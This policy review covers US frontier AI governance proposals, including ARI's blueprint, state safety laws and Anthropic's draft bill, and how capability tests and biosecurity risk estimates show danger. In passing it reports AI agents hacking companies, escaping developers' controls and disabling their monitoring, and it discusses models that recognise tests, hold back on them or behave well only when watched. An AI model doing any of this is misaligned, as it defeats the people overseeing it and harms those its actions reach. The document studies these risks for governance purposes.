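Anderljung and colleagues wanted AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to develop standards from companies' best practices. Developers would report to regulators on what they were building. To secure compliance, a government could rely on voluntary certification, let a supervisory authority fine companies, or require a licence to release a model and perhaps even to train one. The paper suggested starting on standards and reporting at once, but requiring licences only for the riskiest activities, and only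 if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. Rules written too early could become outdated and hard to change, and could burden AI safety research.

### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 came first, signed in 2025. Shortly before the signing, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* listed the bill's main requirements: developers of highly capable models must publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state confidentially and respect whistleblower protections. The state can fine developers that don't comply. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB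 315 also requires a published framework.

ARI calls these laws necessary, but objects that none of them guarantees an adequate framework. A developer could comply fully by publishing a framework that promises very little and keeping those promises. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. ARI also claims, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The paper gives no examples of this, but a disclosure law would not prevent a developer from doing either.

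The laws' sponsors don't consider the matter settled. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they said reports of AI agents hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software were a warning shot.

Some people think disclosure is enough for now. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal, would require frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce risks. It would leave compensation for harm to the common law, under which courts already hear claims about AI, and would stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. This approach is cheap and avoids fixing standards before anyone knows which ones work. But courts mostly act after the harm, and a company that caused an epidemic could not pay for the damage. Disclosure alone is therefore better suited to harms small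 enough to compensate than to the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address.

### Federal standards that cannot fall

ARI's blueprint would keep the published frameworks and add a legal minimum. Each covered developer would write a framework for five risk domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI R&D, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems
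- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations
- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control

For each domain, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also state what test result would require it to respond and when it would notify federal authorities. A named officer would be responsible for the framework, and the regulator would publish it in a public catalogue. The developer would publish its test results when it released a model to the public, and regular risk reports after that.

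After the first round of frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards and update them on a fixed schedule. It would draw on developers' published commitments, technical analysis from CAISI, independent safety research and the combined findings of examinations. The standards could go beyond common industry practice. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next update.

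This might discourage a company from demonstrating an expensive safeguard, since the safeguard could then become compulsory. A company that already has the safeguard might be more willing to demonstrate it, because its competitors would then have to pay for it too. ARI's scheme doesn't depend entirely on companies, because CAISI and independent researchers could also show what is feasible.

ARI would let the regulator raise the minimum but not lower it. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety science advanced, provided the public's safety margin did not shrink. For example, it might drop a slow manual test once researchers had developed a quicker one that caught the same dangers. It could also add risk domains, but only Congress could remove one of the original five.

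The rule against lowering standards would stop a company or a friendly administration from quietly weakening them. However, it would work only if the regulator could compare safety margins across different models and methods. Otherwise, companies would argue that every relaxation left the margin intact, and the regulator would have little evidence to dispute this. The rule would also make a mistaken standard hard to remove, so officials might set the first minimum low. ARI expects the regulator to handle this by revising the standards repeatedly, but does not explain how the regulator would measure a margin.

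### Two questions for examiners

ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which is checking whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which is checking whether the framework meets the federal minimum. The two could be confused in a single audit. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards if a model helps novices complete 60% of the steps in making a pathogen. An examiner checking compliance would look at whether the developer ran the test and added the safeguards if the model reached 60%, while one checking adequacy would look at whether 60% was too high a threshold to meet the federal minimum.

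Federal teams would test the models, and another team would examine the company's safety practices. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran a test it had promised. ARI would apply both to models that a company uses only internally, because such models can become dangerous before the public sees them.

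ARI models the oversight team on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Wills, writing for GovAI, also argues for supervision, in which officials have regular access to a company's staff and confidential information instead of waiting for it to break a published rule. Supervision suits a technology that changes faster than rules do, because a supervisor can ask about a new practice the week it appears. But it also gives individual officials a lot of discretion, and they may grow sympathetic to the staff they see every day.

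The example of banking only partly supports the idea. Federal Reserve supervisors had access to Silicon Valley Bank and found weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023, but they did not make it fix them in time. Supervising AI would also be harder because no measure of AI risk is as well established as a bank's capital.

Homewood and colleagues at GovAI considered a more modest arrangement, in which an outside reviewer checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. A company could commission such a review without waiting for a law. They expected reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but warned that reviews could add costs and damage reputations, and that reviewers could leak sensitive information. These reviews address only ARI's compliance question. A company with a weak framework could pass easily, so a published pass might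 make it look safer than it is.

In a 2023 survey that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 87% of 51 experts already agreed that outsiders should audit how AI companies govern themselves. This shows expert support for the idea, but not that the audits would find problems.

Only the government could impose penalties under ARI's plan. Congress would authorise them for developers that failed to evaluate and address frontier risks adequately, and developers would also face penalties for knowingly false statements in their filings on automated AI R&D. In serious cases, officials would have an emergency power to halt a developer's work, subject to court review. ARI doesn't propose amounts for the penalties. A discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle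 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is 73% of annual revenue for a company at the draft's $500 million revenue threshold, but 0.7% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. A fixed maximum therefore has the least effect on the companies with the most resources to build dangerous systems.

### Bringing in private verifiers

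ARI expects the government to have the expertise to examine developers but too few staff to examine all of them continuously. It would therefore let accredited private companies, which it calls independent verification organisations, take on compliance checks in three phases.

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. In each risk domain, the government and one private verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
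3. In each domain, two private verifiers examine the developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

A domain would move to a later phase only after the regulator certified, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers existed. So cyber testing might reach phase three while the government still did all the work on manipulation. If all five domains reached phase three, each developer would need ten examinations per round, or 60 for six developers. One verifier accredited in more than one domain could do several of these.

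The government would still conduct some examinations itself in every domain and phase, partly so that its staff kept the skills to repeat a verifier's work. It would never delegate judgments about adequacy. Verifiers would have no role in writing or interpreting standards. The regulator would inspect verifiers much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of American public companies.

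Regulatory capture, in which a regulator or examiner comes to serve the industry it oversees, is an obvious danger when companies pay their own examiners. ARI proposes several safeguards:

- Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers.
- The regulator would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer.
- Private and government examiners would rotate between developers, and rules would limit their moves into jobs at the companies they examined.
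- A marked difference between two examinations of the same developer would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

Comparing two examinations is probably the most useful of these, because a verifier chosen by the developer would know that the other examiner's report might contradict a lenient one. But the comparison would not expose an error that both examiners made, which could easily happen if they relied on the same tests.

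The revenue cap would be hard to set in such a small market. If only five developers were covered and a verifier worked equally for all of them, each would provide 20% of the verifier's revenue, so the cap could not be lower than 20% unless the verifier also had other customers. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which means the cap would be weakest while there were few developers.

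ARI would also make verifiers more liable for negligence as the government came to depend on them. Verifiers could have limited protection from liability while officials examined the same domain, which might encourage companies to enter the market. They should lose that protection once their findings became the main check. Developers would get no immunity in any phase, and passing an examination would not protect them from a lawsuit under state law.

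ARI designed its plan to work without a healthy market for private verification, since none exists yet. The plan therefore depends on the government hiring enough specialists. The 2023 paper warned that a regulator without expertise would depend on the industry for information and become easier to capture. ARI suggests borrowing the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory and wants dedicated funding, but it doesn't specify how many staff or how much money the plan would need. The Obernolte–Trahan draft included $300 million for CAISI over three years.

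### Evaluators inside companies and reports on internal use

An examiner who visits on a schedule may miss what happens between visits. IAPS has proposed placing evaluators inside companies under contracts that make their findings credible. On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to independent evaluators for powerful models. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the pledge but urged the federal government to make such commitments enforceable.

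The contract matters because the evaluator works on the company's premises and with its permission. If the company can end the arrangement at will, decide which systems the evaluator sees or prevent publication of the findings, outsiders can't tell whether a favourable report reflects good safety practices or a cautious evaluator. Anderljung and colleagues had already written that outside scrutiny needs expertise, adequate access to the model, enough time and money, and a route for the results to reach the public or a regulator. They warned that a shallow audit could give a false sense of security. A well-written contract could give an evaluator access and a right to report, but not the skill to find a hidden danger.

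ARI's examiners would get their access from a statute, so a developer could not dismiss them after a bad report. But embedded evaluators can start much sooner because they need only a contract, not an act of Congress. The two arrangements also complement each other, because companies that have hosted evaluators will know which documents and systems an examiner needs, and the government could hire some of the evaluators.

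IAPS also wants companies to report how they use their models internally and whether people can still monitor a model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and a monitor can read these for signs of deception or forbidden actions. If companies reported that the steps were no longer informative, a regulator would know to rely on other safeguards. California already receives developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks of internal use. ARI would go further by also applying its standards and examinations to internal models.

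Without reports on internal use, a regulator would first see a model when the developer was ready to release it, perhaps months after the model had started writing the company's code or searching its networks. But the reports come from the developer. A regulator could check some claims against records of computing use, but would need people inside the company to check others.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

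Under ARI's plan, a safety incident or a whistleblower's complaint could lead to an unscheduled examination. Developers would have to report incidents promptly, and a law would protect employees who disclosed violations.

Developers usually file their own incident reports, so the reports are only partly independent. But an incident can leave evidence that the developer doesn't control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. A developer that hides such an event risks having the victim report it. This check is much weaker when the failure stays inside the company, such as when a model disables its monitoring and is then shut down.

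Incident reports also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. They cannot warn of a disaster that has no smaller precursors, so they protect people best if dangerous AI systems fail in minor ways first. In 2026, several AI agents escaped their developers' controls without causing mass casualties, which is encouraging in this narrow sense.

Whistleblowers can report what a company has chosen not to record or disclose. An employee may know, for example, that managers ignored a test result or changed a threshold after a model had crossed it. A regulator cannot count on whistleblowing, because it depends on somebody noticing the problem, understanding that it matters and being willing to risk their career. But it takes few public resources, and it becomes more useful when the company has published a framework that employees can compare with its conduct.

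Congress was considering a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which ARI urged the Senate to pass in September. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft contained whistleblower protections, and they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the revised bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new system and would let developers weigh for themselves the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model.

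### Cost to innovation

All these duties take staff time, and some would delay products. Anderljung and colleagues worried most about smaller companies and suggested subsidies to help them comply. They also acknowledged that regulation can strengthen established companies even when the regulator is competent. ARI would exempt smaller companies through its compute and spending thresholds. It has not published an estimate of the costs to the companies it would cover.

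Preparing documents and hosting examiners is unlikely to be a large expense for a company that spends more than $100 million a year on training. Delay could cost the company far more, especially if a dispute about a safeguard stopped a release while competitors continued. The public would lose little by waiting a month for a better coding assistant, but waiting that long for a model that speeds up medical research might be a serious loss.

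The United States already intervenes in releases without such a law. The Trump administration imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic had to suspend its models for nearly three weeks. A published standard and a right to go to court could make releases more predictable than this approach. That supports ARI's case only if its system would replace these interventions, since developers would have to deal with both if an administration kept using export controls and informal pressure.

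In Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, ARI president Brad Carson compares AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies, all of which have clear federal rules. The comparison shows that large industries can operate under safety regulation, but it offers little guidance on the right standard for AI, since regulators of cars and drugs can draw on decades of accident and trial data.

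### The companies' proposals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published blueprints for federal legislation. OpenAI released its blueprint on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, according to Khan (2026), whose *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines the blueprint provision by provision. That summer, ARI argued that no existing law or proposal required developers' safety practices to address the risks adequately, a criticism of OpenAI's plan as well as the others.

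Anthropic later turned its plan, the Advanced AI Framework, into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The framework would apply to developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with little revenue that spent $300 million on one very large training run could therefore have duties under ARI's plan but none under Anthropic's.

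The draft shares several elements with ARI's blueprint. Developers would test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would assess developers regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

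The proposals differ mainly in who sets the standards and who checks the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Companies would have an incentive to hire the cheapest and least demanding evaluator. ARI's payment fund, government accreditation and second examination are meant to prevent this.

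According to CNA, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster. The draft defines disaster as over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The judge would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving it available.

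ARI criticised the draft on 19 October over its safety standards, assurance and override of state law. These objections follow from conditions ARI had published in the summer, when it asked for government-set standards, government-approved private assurers and no override of state law without both. ARI's public opposition is also some evidence that Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, Carson's other group, has not bought ARI's support.

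Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse those two powers, so a legislator who took safety seriously might still want to restrict them. He also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors on continuously and giving them better access to information.

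The argument is stronger for the shutdown power than for rulemaking. A court can protect a company from an arbitrary order, and ARI would also require court review. But if only Congress can update the standards, the law will keep reflecting what lawmakers understood about AI safety when they passed it. Mowshowitz thinks the draft shows that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. That is speculation about motive, although Anthropic's experience in June would give the company a reason to fear enforcement.

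*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised changes to its draft bill. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. State standards for evaluators would answer part of ARI's complaint about assurance, but they would not give the federal government a way to set safety standards.

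| | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The regulator sets a minimum and revises it on a fixed cycle | Strong rulemaking powers | Almost no rulemaking |
| Outside examiners | Government first, accredited private verifiers later | Private evaluators who need a licence | Private evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Whistleblowers | Protected; a complaint can trigger an examination | No route for reporting violations, according to ARI | Protected |
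| State frontier laws | Stay in force; federal compliance satisfies equal or weaker duties | Overridden at once | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

### State law and the nine-year sunset

Congress has been more divided over preemption, the federal override of state law, than over most of the safety duties. Industry groups argue that companies should not face different rules in every state. When Massachusetts considered annual third-party safety audits, an industry letter included a complaint about "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The complaint has some merit where state duties conflict, or where one state could suspend a model that the whole country uses. It is less persuasive for reporting requirements, since a large company can send similar documents to several governments.

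ARI would handle overlap between federal and state law by comparing individual duties. A developer that complied with a federal duty would automatically satisfy a state duty if the federal one covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. For example, a developer that met a three-day federal limit for incident reports would also satisfy California's 15-day limit. If the federal limit were 30 days, the developer would still have to meet California's. States could also pass stricter laws.

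The blueprint gives states more room than ARI had insisted on shortly before. ARI's minimum conditions for any federal law accepted a narrow override of state rules on subjects such as catastrophic-risk testing, as long as the federal system was strong. ARI would prefer the blueprint's approach but might accept a law from Congress that meets only the minimum conditions. Both documents rule out any immunity for developers that comply with federal law.

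The FRONTIER Act would cancel the state laws immediately, but it relies on a market of private evaluators that Carson says would take years to develop. Developers might therefore have fewer effective duties in the first few years than they have now. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. When that draft appeared, Carson warned that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*.

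Anthropic has said much the same in principle. In June it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, the Miami Herald reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. It disagrees with ARI about how strong a federal law must be before it can replace state laws.

ARI's whole system would expire nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Each part would be reviewed in the later years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report before the deadline. An expiry date forces lawmakers to check whether the system works, and makes it easier to end one that has become useless or captured. It also lets opponents end the system by doing nothing, possibly when AI is far more dangerous than it was at the start.

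ARI would leave state laws in place, so the duties in those laws would apply directly again if the federal system lapsed. The June draft's limits on states would also have expired after three years, along with its auditing and transparency rules. The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date, so states could not fill the gap if the federal government failed to build the evaluation market or stopped enforcing its own rules.

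## Capability tests and whether they reveal danger in time

Safety standards, outside examiners and emergency powers help only if somebody notices that a model has become dangerous. Incident reports and whistleblowers reveal some dangers, but a capability evaluation can find one before it harms anyone. ARI would make such tests mandatory. GovAI researchers have studied how to interpret and report them, and IAPS wants the government to pay for better ones.

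### From a test to a decision

A capability evaluation leads to a decision in five steps:

1. The developer describes a threat scenario, such as a science graduate with little laboratory experience trying to make a dangerous virus.
2. It chooses a test of something the attacker would need to do.
3. It runs the test and compares the model's score with that of human experts or an earlier model.
4. It checks whether the score has reached a threshold, ideally one it set in advance.
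5. If so, it adds a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or delays the release.

The test is often a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a developer can easily rerun on every new model. An uplift trial is slower but resembles the real threat more closely. Researchers give one group of people access to the model and another group only the internet, then compare what the two groups accomplish.

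These steps protect people only if dangerous capabilities grow gradually enough, and visibly enough, for a test to register the danger before harm occurs. Every proposal that relies on testing requires this premise. How gradual the growth must be depends on how long the developer needs to respond:

highest safe threshold = dangerous score − (monthly rise × months needed to respond)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, scores rise by 4 points a month, and a safeguard takes five months to build. For the safeguard to be ready in time, the threshold can be no higher than 50. If scores rise by 8 points a month, the threshold can be no higher than 30, and the developer may have to restrict models that are still far from dangerous.

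A sudden jump between models doesn't necessarily make the test useless. If a new model goes straight from 40 to 75, a developer that tests it before giving anyone access can still hold it back until a safeguard is ready. But the jump is a serious problem if the company's own engineers start using the model before the tests are finished, or if someone steals the weights. Open models have a different weakness, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability that the tests missed.

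### Righetti's estimate

A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a capability would cause. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated this for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five people makes and releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
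- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also do it in the real world without anyone stopping them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti then asked what would change if an AI system passed two thresholds. It would pass the first if, in an uplift trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months was 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. It would pass the second if graduates using AI wrote attack plans that a panel of national security judges scored at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

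The table gives his central estimates and those of his reviewers, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without the AI capabilities | With them, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus (Righetti) | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
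| Yearly chance of an epidemic (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year (reviewers) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The number of capable people rises about elevenfold because there are so many graduates. Righetti counts about 20 million worldwide with enough money, compared with 150,000 people with a PhD in laboratory biology. He thinks a graduate is less likely than a biology PhD to attempt such an attack, so his estimate of the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold.

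The estimated 12,000 additional deaths depend on more than the 10-point rise among graduates. Righetti also assumes that the same AI would double the laboratory success rate of biology PhDs, from 20% to 40%, and raise that of people without science degrees from 0.1% to 1%. He assumes too that people in the two less expert groups would be twice as likely to try, because they would have a better chance of succeeding. If the graduates' success rate rose to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. A developer that found a 10-point rise in a trial could not conclude from that alone that its model would cause 12,000 more deaths.

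Expected deaths are spread over many possible outcomes, and in most years there would be no such epidemic at all. Dividing the additional deaths by the additional probability gives the size of epidemic that the headline figures imply:

12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) = 12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Righetti's own input is higher, at about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. This is probably because 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards, while the headline figures are midpoints of many simulations. Multiplying 2.5 million by the additional probability would give about 21,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

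The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's report, so their broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Some individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The reviewers' overall range also widened with each step towards real harm, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. For the six experts alone, the midpoint for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

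The number of people who would attempt an attack is especially hard to estimate, and no test of an AI model can measure it. Official records miss plots that failed or that the police never publicised. Some experts told Righetti that the number of people in the United States who intended to use ricin, a poison, was more than 30 times what public incidents suggested.

Righetti thinks crossing the two thresholds would justify targeted safeguards, and compares this with making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars. The comparison suits his central estimate better than the top of his range, where AI would contribute to about 300,000 expected deaths a year. He also studied only one kind of attack, leaving out states, larger groups and chemical weapons, so the total risk from an AI system with these abilities would be higher. His estimate is too uncertain to set a threshold, but a regulator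 can use it to see which assumptions would have to be wrong for a given threshold to be too high.

### Forecasts and a laboratory trial

GovAI researchers also contributed to a larger survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then revised their estimates under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

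The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But when the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it already matched the top team in April 2025. It had probably also passed a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

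*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the 22.1% that virologists with internet access averaged on questions in their own specialities.

This supports one half of the premise, because the benchmark revealed the ability before any known attacker had used it to cause an epidemic. But it weakens the other half, because a government that had planned around the experts' dates would have thought it had about five more years to prepare.

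A warning is also more useful if a good response exists, and the experts were fairly optimistic that one does. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard, which would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help. Governments would have to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The developers' safeguards would be hard to maintain if open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones, as one researcher estimates.

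The benchmark result did not establish that o3 could help a novice in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, tested this with AI models available in mid-2025, some of them without their biological safeguards. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2% of those with AI completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

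If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a 10-percentage-point fall to a 7-point rise. The trial is therefore evidence against a rise as large as Righetti's 10 points for those models and tasks, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. It is also not an exact test of his threshold, which allows three months instead of eight weeks and requires a complete virus.

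Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. Virologists did worst, predicting 40% and 30%. After learning the results, participants in a follow-up survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still took the method seriously, since their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

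Experts had thus underestimated how soon AI would do well on virology questions, and then overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), however, found that AI could bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond on biology tasks done at a computer. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work, may partly explain the difference. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) named it among the things that make AI's effect on biological capability hard to measure.

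A threshold based on the virology benchmark would have triggered safeguards in April 2025, while one based on the laboratory trial would not have triggered them for the models tested. If safeguards impose little burden, acting on the benchmark is safer because it gives developers time to prepare before models can give comparable help in the laboratory. But each early alarm makes the next one easier to dismiss, and companies will object more strongly if the safeguard is a delayed release instead of a filter.

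### What developers report about their tests

Outsiders can judge a test result only if they know how the developer obtained it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Three of the paper's eight authors, including Righetti, worked for GovAI or independently; others came from METR and SecureBio, which evaluate models themselves.

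STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test concerns, what result would indicate it or rule it out, and an example question.
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards active, and how hard it tried to get the best performance.
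- **Performance:** average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- **Baseline:** how human experts or another suitable comparison performed.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what evidence would prove it wrong, and how long it had to consider the results before release.

Elicitation matters because a careless test makes a model look safer than it is. A developer might test a version that refuses dangerous questions and report a low score, even though a user who got around the refusals could still get the dangerous knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when publishing a detail would help attackers, the developer should instead give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm it in the report.

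*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in full or in part by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusions.

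One of their examples shows how much these details can matter. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%, which could have suggested that o3 was no more capable. When SecureBio used its harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their limit, so they didn't show the improvement.

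STREAM would help an outside expert notice this sort of problem. Its criteria cover how a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet all of them while accurately describing a poor test. It also came out as a voluntary standard. If the regulator in ARI's blueprint adopted similar criteria, they would have more force, because developers would have to justify their tests and examiners could check those justifications.

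### How tests can miss danger

The o3 example is a case of saturation, when models score so highly on a benchmark that it no longer separates a capable model from a more capable one. Biology tests are vulnerable to this because developers often treat a score below expert level as grounds for ruling out danger. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Once a model has passed the experts, developers can no longer use these tests to rule out danger, and higher scores are little evidence of how much more dangerous the model has become.

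Tests of long tasks have a similar limit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly all of these tasks might manage tasks of 20 hours or of 200. METR therefore can't measure well the most worrying capabilities for dangers that require long independent work, such as a sustained cyberattack or research on better AI systems.

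A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *After Mythos*, a memo for IAPS, Rosen and Covino say that models increasingly do this, but they give no figures. The problem resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning about corporate safety evidence. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Volkswagen's engineers designed that behaviour, whereas a model might infer from an artificial-looking task that it is being evaluated.

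A high capability score remains informative even if the model recognises the test, because recognising a test does not help it solve a problem beyond its ability. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. Test awareness is a greater problem for tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, because a model that behaves well only under observation would pass them every time. Rosen and Covino think existing methods cannot measure propensity adequately in any case.

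They also think evaluators give too little weight to scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work through many steps. Users can improve the scaffolding after release without changing the model, so the same model may be able to do more six months later than it did in tests before release.

Outside tests also come late for models that companies already use internally. Rosen and Covino note that testing of these models is voluntary and uneven, and that CAISI's agreements with developers appear to cover only models they intend to release. Some internal models are never released, so the government might never test them.

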